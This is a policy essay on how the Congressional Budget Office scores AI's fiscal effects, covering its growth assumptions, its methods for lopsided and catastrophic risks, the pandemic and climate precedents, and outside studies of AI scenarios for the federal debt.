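After the House Budget Committee's oversight hearing on November 18, 2025, eight representatives sent questions. Two of them, Glenn Grothman and Addison McDowell, asked about AI, specifically CBO's own use of it. Both submitted three identically worded questions about whether CBO could build an AI platform to give congressional offices quick, informal cost estimates. McDowell also asked how the agency was using AI to improve its modeling and other work.

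The Senate Finance Committee's fiscal subcommittee held a hearing on the economic outlook on March 11, 2026, a month after CBO published the baseline that included growth from AI. Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren followed up with questions about federal spending, Medicare's hospital fund, household saving, tariffs and missile defense. This fits former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf's complaint that Congress is not grappling with AI's fiscal effects.

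Members of Congress could ask CBO whether its estimates about AI have changed, as Warren did with tariffs. CBO's February report had estimated that foreign exporters absorbed about 5 percent of the cost of tariffs. Warren asked whether the agency had checked that estimate since, and CBO replied that some newer evidence put the share at 10 to 15 percent by late 2025. By asking the same question about CBO's estimate that AI adds 0.1 percentage point to productivity growth, members could learn of a change in the agency's thinking months before a new forecast.

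The House Budget Committee has made more use of CBO's work on AI. It asked for the December 2024 report and then used it to argue for modernizing the government, although CBO had not estimated the total possible savings.

CBO's experience with tax enforcement suggests caution about such savings. After Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) more money in 2022, CBO estimated that enforcement would bring in an extra $7.1 billion by the end of 2024. It later lowered its projections, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors. The IRS has reported $1.3 billion from certain initiatives but has not tracked all the revenue from the new funding, so CBO still cannot tell how far off its estimate was. CBO would have the same trouble checking an estimate of what AI would add to tax collection, unless the IRS kept better records.

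### The growth dispute with the administration

CBO expects the economy to grow by about 1.8 percent a year after inflation, and the administration expects 3 percent. Over ten years the difference compounds to an economy about 12 percent larger:

$$\left(\frac{1.03}{1.018}\right)^{10} \approx 1.12$$

AI accounts for about 1 percent of output in CBO's forecast for 2036, so CBO could triple its AI assumption and still be far from the administration's number. If the whole gap between the two forecasts came from productivity, it would be worth roughly $3.6 trillion over the decade under the rule of thumb of $300 billion for each 0.1 point, compared with $24.4 trillion of deficits in the baseline. This is a crude extrapolation from a much smaller change.

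Even 3 percent falls well short of the 5 to 6 percent a year, after inflation, that CBO director Swagel thinks it would take to stabilize the debt by growth alone. (The Budget Lab at Yale's model needs much less.)

In response to Grassley's questions in March, CBO estimated that holding all spending other than interest to its average share of GDP from 1970 to 2019 would reduce deficits before interest by $5.6 trillion over 2027 to 2036. Debt would still reach about 106 percent of GDP in 2036, compared with 120 percent in the baseline and about 100 percent now. On these numbers, neither the administration's growth nor a return to the old level of spending would be enough on its own to stop the debt ratio from rising.

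Both forecasts remain in use because the president's budget uses the administration's and Congress normally measures bills against CBO's. A member who prefers the administration's forecast of faster growth can cite it in a debate, but a bill's official cost will still generally be based on CBO's.

### CBO's capacity and its competitors

CBO has asked for money to raise its staff from about 270 to 285. It has less than half the staff of the Congressional Research Service and less than a tenth that of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In May 2025 it warned that another year of flat funding would prevent it from adding analysts in areas of intense interest to Congress, such as immigration, health care and the dynamic effects of policies. AI was not among these examples, although a serious estimate of an AI bill would need dynamic analysis most.

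CBO's workload is large. For the 2025 defense authorization bill alone, it reviewed 3,563 proposed amendments, mainly to see whether each would affect mandatory spending or revenue. Committees increasingly ask for help while they draft bills, and for estimates of bills that go to a vote without committee review. Some estimates take months. When Representative Buddy Carter asked CBO to prioritize a bill on Medicare drug payments, the agency replied in January 2026 that it expected to have a range of estimates by late spring.

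More frequent baselines would add to this work and keep the AI assumption more current. AI changes within months, and the current assumption rests on an economic forecast with a cutoff in early December 2025. Representative Brandon Gill's Congressional Budget Office Scheduling Reform Act would make CBO announce the dates of its main reports by the end of the previous year, but it would not require additional reports. Congressional staff who doubt the AI assumption can use a CBO workbook to test other economic scenarios.

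CBO also uses AI to save time. It formed a working group in April 2023, agreed on terms with OpenAI that July, and let staff experiment with the free version of ChatGPT. In November it began evaluating GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. All staff now have access to two secure commercial AI platforms, which they use to write code, summarize draft bills and document their work.

The platform that Grothman and McDowell proposed would be a much bigger step. CBO said it had not yet considered one and would need data engineers, software engineers, AI specialists and security experts to build it. The platform would also need safeguards, because its answers could reveal confidential data used in some of CBO's models. CBO offered to prepare a plan and a budget if Congress wanted one.

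Outside groups may use AI to estimate a bill's effects before CBO does. If AI can summarize bills and write model code for CBO's analysts, it can do the same for a think tank or a lobbying firm, and some of CBO's code is already public. Representative Lloyd Smucker pointed out that the Budget Lab at Yale had built an open-source model from the code for CBO's capital tax model. Competing estimates would be most useful before a committee votes on a bill, when CBO often has only preliminary figures and not every member has seen them.

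Even with AI, outsiders would need their own legal access to tax records and other restricted information to reproduce the results of many of CBO's models. Cheaper modeling also makes it easier to produce a score that suits whoever paid for it, so readers would have to check the assumptions behind each one. Members of Congress can cite CCIA's $561 billion figure in speeches, but the Budget Committees will generally still use CBO's number.

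## What CBO's methods do with unlikely but very large outcomes

CBO said in January 2026 that it develops its projections to "fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes". This is a sensible target for most of the budget, because actual results are about as likely to be above the projection as below it. It works less well when there is a small chance of a very large outcome in one direction.

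### What a central estimate hides

Take an invented example. There is a 90 percent chance that AI raises output in 2036 by 1 percent, an 8 percent chance that it raises output by 10 percent, and a 2 percent chance that it causes a disaster that halves output. The median outcome is a gain of 1 percent. The mean is a little lower:

$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 10 + 0.02 \times (-50) = 0.7$$

A reader given only the mean or the median would expect AI to make the economy slightly larger, and wouldn't learn of the 2 percent risk of losing half of it. If the chance of that loss rose to 10 percent and the chance of the 1 percent gain fell by the same amount, the median would still be a gain of 1 percent, while the mean would fall to a loss of 3.4 percent.

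CBO's forecast is not a pure median. Its economic projections include the average probability of a recession without predicting when one will happen, according to its primer on uncertainty (CBO, 2025). CBO can estimate that probability because recessions are common, but there is no such record for an AI disaster. CBO's productivity forecast also relies on past data, and it includes a large break with the past only if analysts adjust for one. Betz (2025), in *CBO’s Economic Forecast*, said that the agency based long-run growth in total factor productivity on a weighted average of the previous 25 years, then adjusted it for policies or economic changes that differ significantly from that period.

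Publishing a range around the projection can still leave out an unlikely disaster. CBO often gives the range that it thinks has a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome. In the example, both ends of that range would be a gain of 1 percent. Even a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would run from 1 percent to 10 percent, because the disaster has only a 2 percent chance and falls below the 5th percentile. In a 2005 report, CBO described measuring the uncertainty in its budget projections by the size of its past errors. A range built that way can't include a kind of event that has never happened.

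### How CBO scores lopsided costs

For programs that cost money only if an uncertain variable reaches a trigger level, CBO considers a range of outcomes and their probabilities. CBO's *Estimating the Cost of One-Sided Bets* (2020) describes this method.

To take another invented example, suppose a program pays farmers the difference whenever the price of corn falls below $4 a bushel, and the central forecast is $4.50. At that price the program costs nothing. But if prices of $3.50, $4.50 and $5.50 are equally likely, the government has a one-in-three chance of paying 50 cents a bushel. On a billion bushels, the expected cost is about $167 million, so an estimate of zero would be too low on average.

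CBO takes a similar approach to accidents. The Railway Safety Act of 2023 would have created a fund to reimburse communities for responding to spills of hazardous materials. Using Transportation Department data, CBO estimated about 80 spills a year at an average cost of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year in total. It expected most spills to cost less than the average and the worst to cost several times more. Using the average cost, rather than the cost of a typical spill, counts the expensive spills in proportion to how often they happen.

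So CBO can include an unlikely outcome in a score, but only if the outcome would trigger a federal payment and CBO has some way to estimate how often that would happen. CBO's *Explaining Analytical Methods* also lists work on federal insurance for crops, floods and terrorism. Terrorism insurance is probably the closest to AI, because large attacks are rare and the people behind them adapt, so past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks.

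### Why prevention scores as a cost

Suppose a bill spends $1 billion a year on AI safety and cuts the invented 2 percent risk to 1 percent, raising the chance of the 1 percent gain by the same amount. Expected output in 2036 would be about 0.5 percent higher, or roughly $235 billion based on CBO's GDP projection. Expected federal revenue that year would be about $42 billion higher if the government collected its usual share.

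The score would show a cost of up to $10 billion over ten years and, most likely, no savings. A conventional estimate excludes the avoided loss of output and the resulting revenue. A dynamic estimate could include them, but only if the baseline contained some probability of the disaster. If the baseline reflects the median, the bill would have no estimated effect on output, because the median is a gain of 1 percent with or without it.

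Other losses would not count under any kind of scoring. A cost estimate covers only federal money, so it leaves out lives saved and private property protected. It also stops at the end of the budget window, even if most of the danger comes later. Savings on disaster relief are hard to claim when Congress funds the relief through annual appropriations, because the baseline raises those appropriations with inflation, regardless of the odds of a disaster.

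CBO can count prevention as a saving when the government is already committed to paying for the damage. For example, if a bill reduced claims on federal flood insurance, CBO could compare the claims expected under the bill with those in its baseline. No comparable federal program pays out after an AI disaster.

The problem also arises outside disaster policy. *CBO Scoring of Secondary Effects*, a note by a Yale law student, examines legislation's indirect effects on the budget and proposes a scoring change that it argues would save money, improve enforcement by federal agencies and remove distortions from the legislative process. CBO is freer to count avoided losses outside its cost estimates. For example, its *Disaster Preparation and Relief* lists a report on how much damage flood-adaptation projects could prevent.

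### Pandemics and climate change

CBO has studied disasters when members asked or when there was enough research to use. In December 2005, at the request of Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist, it assessed how an influenza pandemic would affect the economy. California Healthline's *Severe Flu Pandemic Would Move U.S. Into Recession, CBO Report Finds* reported that CBO estimated a loss of 5 percent of GDP in a severe pandemic, and a one-third of 1 percent chance of such a pandemic in any year. The corrected version of CBO's *A Potential Influenza Pandemic* (2006) lowered the estimated loss to about 4.25 percent, and put the loss in a mild pandemic at about 1 percent.

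According to a later CBO summary, the mild case, which resembled the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, had 75 million Americans infected and 100,000 dead. The severe case, which resembled the Spanish flu of 1918–1919, had 90 million infected.

The risk of a severe pandemic would barely have shown up in a central estimate. A one-third of 1 percent annual chance of losing 4.25 percent of GDP is an expected loss of 0.014 percent of GDP a year, too small to notice in a growth forecast. But the chance of at least one severe pandemic over a ten-year budget window was about 3 percent. When the coronavirus pandemic arrived, CBO had to make new projections of unemployment and other indicators while the economy was changing rapidly.

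For climate change, CBO published estimates of unlikely outcomes along with the average. Insurance Journal's *US GDP Could Take a Big Hit From Climate Change by 2100* (2025) reports that CBO expects rising temperatures to leave GDP 4 percent lower in 2100, on average, than if temperatures stayed at their 2024 level. CBO sees a 5 percent chance that GDP will be at least 21 percent lower, and a similar chance that it will be at least 6 percent higher. The average alone doesn't show this asymmetry, in which the low threshold is 17 points from the average and the high one is 10. A companion report, CBO's *The Risks of Climate Change to the United States*, focuses on the 5th and 95th percentiles where possible.

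These studies show that CBO is willing to analyze unlikely outcomes, including some far beyond the budget window. They are only a partial precedent for AI, because nobody has data on an AI disaster comparable to what CBO had for influenza and climate. CBO could base its influenza analysis on past pandemics and its climate analysis on published research on both temperatures and economic damage.

### Scenarios for AI and the budget

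CBO's regular work on alternative outcomes covers more ordinary surprises. *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, published by CBO in May 2025, tested eight departures from the agency's long-term projections, six economic and two budgetary. The baseline had federal debt rising from 100 percent of GDP in 2025 to 156 percent in 2055. If productivity grew 0.5 percentage point a year faster, debt would reach only 113 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). That would eliminate about three-quarters of the projected increase.

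The extra 0.5 percentage point of growth in the scenario is five times what CBO now assumes AI will add, and CBO didn't attribute it to AI alone, so the scenario isn't a forecast about AI. Slower productivity growth would raise debt about as much as faster growth would lower it. In the 2023 edition, CBO projected that debt would reach 181 percent of GDP in 2053, or 137 percent if productivity grew 0.5 point faster and 228 percent if it grew 0.5 point slower.

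Three outside studies in 2026 looked at AI specifically. Dynan and colleagues, who include the former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf, started from CBO's newer projection of debt at 175 percent of GDP in 2056 and examined four scenarios:

- TFP grows 0.5 point a year faster and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP.
- TFP grows just as fast, but all the extra income goes to the top fifth of households. Debt is lower by 49 percent of GDP, because these households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for everyone.
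- AI also pushes about 3 million people out of work at any given time. Debt is roughly the same as in the previous case, since the study assumes that the remaining workers make up the lost labor.
- TFP grows a full point faster, unemployment rises by 2 points, labor force participation falls by 4, and all the gains go to owners of capital in the top fifth. Debt is again lower by 49 percent of GDP. Growth is twice as fast, but the study assumes a tax rate of only 15 percent on the extra capital income. If workers in the top fifth shared in the gains, the reduction would be 94 percent of GDP.

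The first result is smaller than CBO's 43 points for the same boost to productivity, partly because it is based on higher discretionary spending. In CBO's scenario, this spending falls to 4.0 percent of GDP by 2056 as the economy grows. Dynan and her colleagues thought that unrealistic and used 4.5 percent.

All four results assume that Congress doesn't respond, which Elmendorf told The Center Square he neither expected nor recommended. A response could easily cost more than the growth brings in. A universal basic income of $15,000 a year, for example, would cost more than $5 trillion a year. Elmendorf would start with training and job placement, by reviving a program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade and opening it to people who lose jobs for any reason. That program received $633.6 million in 2021 and served 107,454 people, or about $5,900 each. At that cost per person, helping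 3 million people would cost about $18 billion a year.

The Budget Lab at Yale, whose model kept debt at about 100 percent of GDP with full employment, also tested what would happen if AI displaced workers. Its baseline without an AI surge had debt at 118 percent in 2035, according to Axios (2026). When many workers left the labor force and received $5,500 a year in aid, debt was 108 percent. When the aid was $42,000, about the value of retirement benefits, debt was 112 percent. Job losses and aid together therefore eliminated a little under half of the improvement with the smaller payments and about two-thirds with the larger ones.

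The Brookings paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) models four ten-year scenarios: a broad productivity boom, a boom that disrupts the labor market, a boom centered on health, and a combination of all three. In the model, a once-in-a-generation boom cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. But longer lives, lower employment, a shift of income toward capital, higher interest rates and an AI arms race could together offset more than half of that improvement.

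Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, put the gain at $2.2 trillion by 2036. This looks like the improvement in the 2036 deficit alone, though it could easily be read as a ten-year total. Brookings puts the gain for that year at 5 percent of GDP, which is close to $2.2 trillion under CBO's GDP projection.

| Study | Scenario | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
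| CBO | Productivity growth 0.5 point faster | Debt 113% of GDP, 2055 | 156% |
| Dynan and colleagues | TFP growth 0.5 point faster, gains shared | Debt 136%, 2056 | 175% |
| Dynan and colleagues | TFP growth 1 point faster, gains to capital | Debt 126%, 2056 | 175% |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Full employment | Debt 100%, 2035 | 118% |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Fewer workers, generous aid | Debt 112%, 2035 | 118% |
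| Harris and colleagues | Broad productivity boom | Deficit 2%, 2036 | About 6% |

A Washington Examiner article describes a model in which faster growth from higher productivity increases the deficit, because spending on interest and health care rises by more than tax revenue.

None of the scenarios in the three studies involves a catastrophe or people losing control of AI systems. Dynan and her colleagues explicitly leave out national security and the regulation of AI. The arms race in the Brookings study comes closest, but the study treats it as extra defense spending, with no war. AI makes the economy more productive in every scenario, so the studies cover the 8 percent branch of the invented example but not the 2 percent branch. They provide evidence about growth, jobs and taxes, but not about how much a disaster would cost.

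### Whether CBO should do more

One proposal is for CBO to publish AI scenarios routinely, including bad ones, beside its baseline. The economist Charles Manski has made a broader argument for showing uncertainty. Manski worries that Congress's agreement to take CBO's scores at face value will eventually break down if the scores look more certain than they are, and thinks CBO should act before a disgruntled group in Congress or the media forces the issue. (Manski later commented on a draft of CBO's 2025 primer, which still describes a single number for each cost estimate.)

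A single number is practical because Congress uses scores to enforce budget limits, and a range could fall on both sides of a limit. That is a good argument for keeping point estimates in scores, but it doesn't apply to a separate report on scenarios.

Probabilities are harder to estimate, because CBO's analysts have no special knowledge of whether an AI system could escape control. CBO's primer lists the lack of historical data on new technologies as a common problem even for ordinary estimates. Dynan and her colleagues, who include a former CBO director, declined to assign probabilities to scenarios much milder than a catastrophe. Elmendorf told The Center Square that his own forecast would include a bigger boost from AI than CBO's 0.1 point, but also that "I don't think anybody can know" the real number. If CBO published a 2 percent chance of disaster on this evidence, members who disliked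 the figure could reasonably call it a guess, and might then trust CBO's other numbers less.

CBO could avoid this by describing what a disaster would do to the budget without saying how likely one is. Readers may still treat such a scenario as a forecast. CBO gave no probability for its optimistic productivity scenario, but the Irish Times reported that the White House's economic team believed in it.

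CBO's models may also be unable to handle an extreme case. When Representative David Schweikert asked about extending the 2017 tax cuts with interest rates one percentage point higher than projected, debt passed 250 percent of GDP and the models stopped working, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. If output halved in 2036, debt would rise from 120 percent of GDP to 240 percent without any new borrowing. CBO would probably need a simpler model to analyze such a case, and the results would be rough.

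Another proposal is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Its technical staff could describe how an AI disaster might unfold, and CBO could estimate the effects on revenue, benefits and borrowing. CBO's climate work similarly drew on outside research for its temperature projections. But the revived office would have as little evidence as CBO about how likely such a disaster is, and the Government Accountability Office already writes technology assessments. The case for reviving the office is stronger if Congress wants regular advice on AI than if it wants one number for CBO to use.

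Members of Congress can already get some of this from CBO. CBO's scenario workbook lets anyone change productivity growth, labor force growth, interest rates and inflation, though it has no setting for a sudden disaster. Members who want more can write to the director. On June 25, 2026, Senator Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO what would happen to the debt over 30 years if interest rates rose to one percentage point above its projections (Merkley 2026).

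CBO answered in September that debt would reach 222 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 175 percent, and that the economy would be 3 percent smaller, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release from Merkley's office. By September, the rate on ten-year Treasury notes was 5.2 percent, compared with the 4.1 percent average CBO had projected for the year, so the scenario no longer looked remote.

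A member could ask in a similar letter what would happen to the budget if an AI disaster cut output by 10 or 20 percent. The member would choose the size of the loss, and CBO would not have to judge its probability. But this depends on a member thinking to ask, and members' written questions to CBO have rarely mentioned AI.
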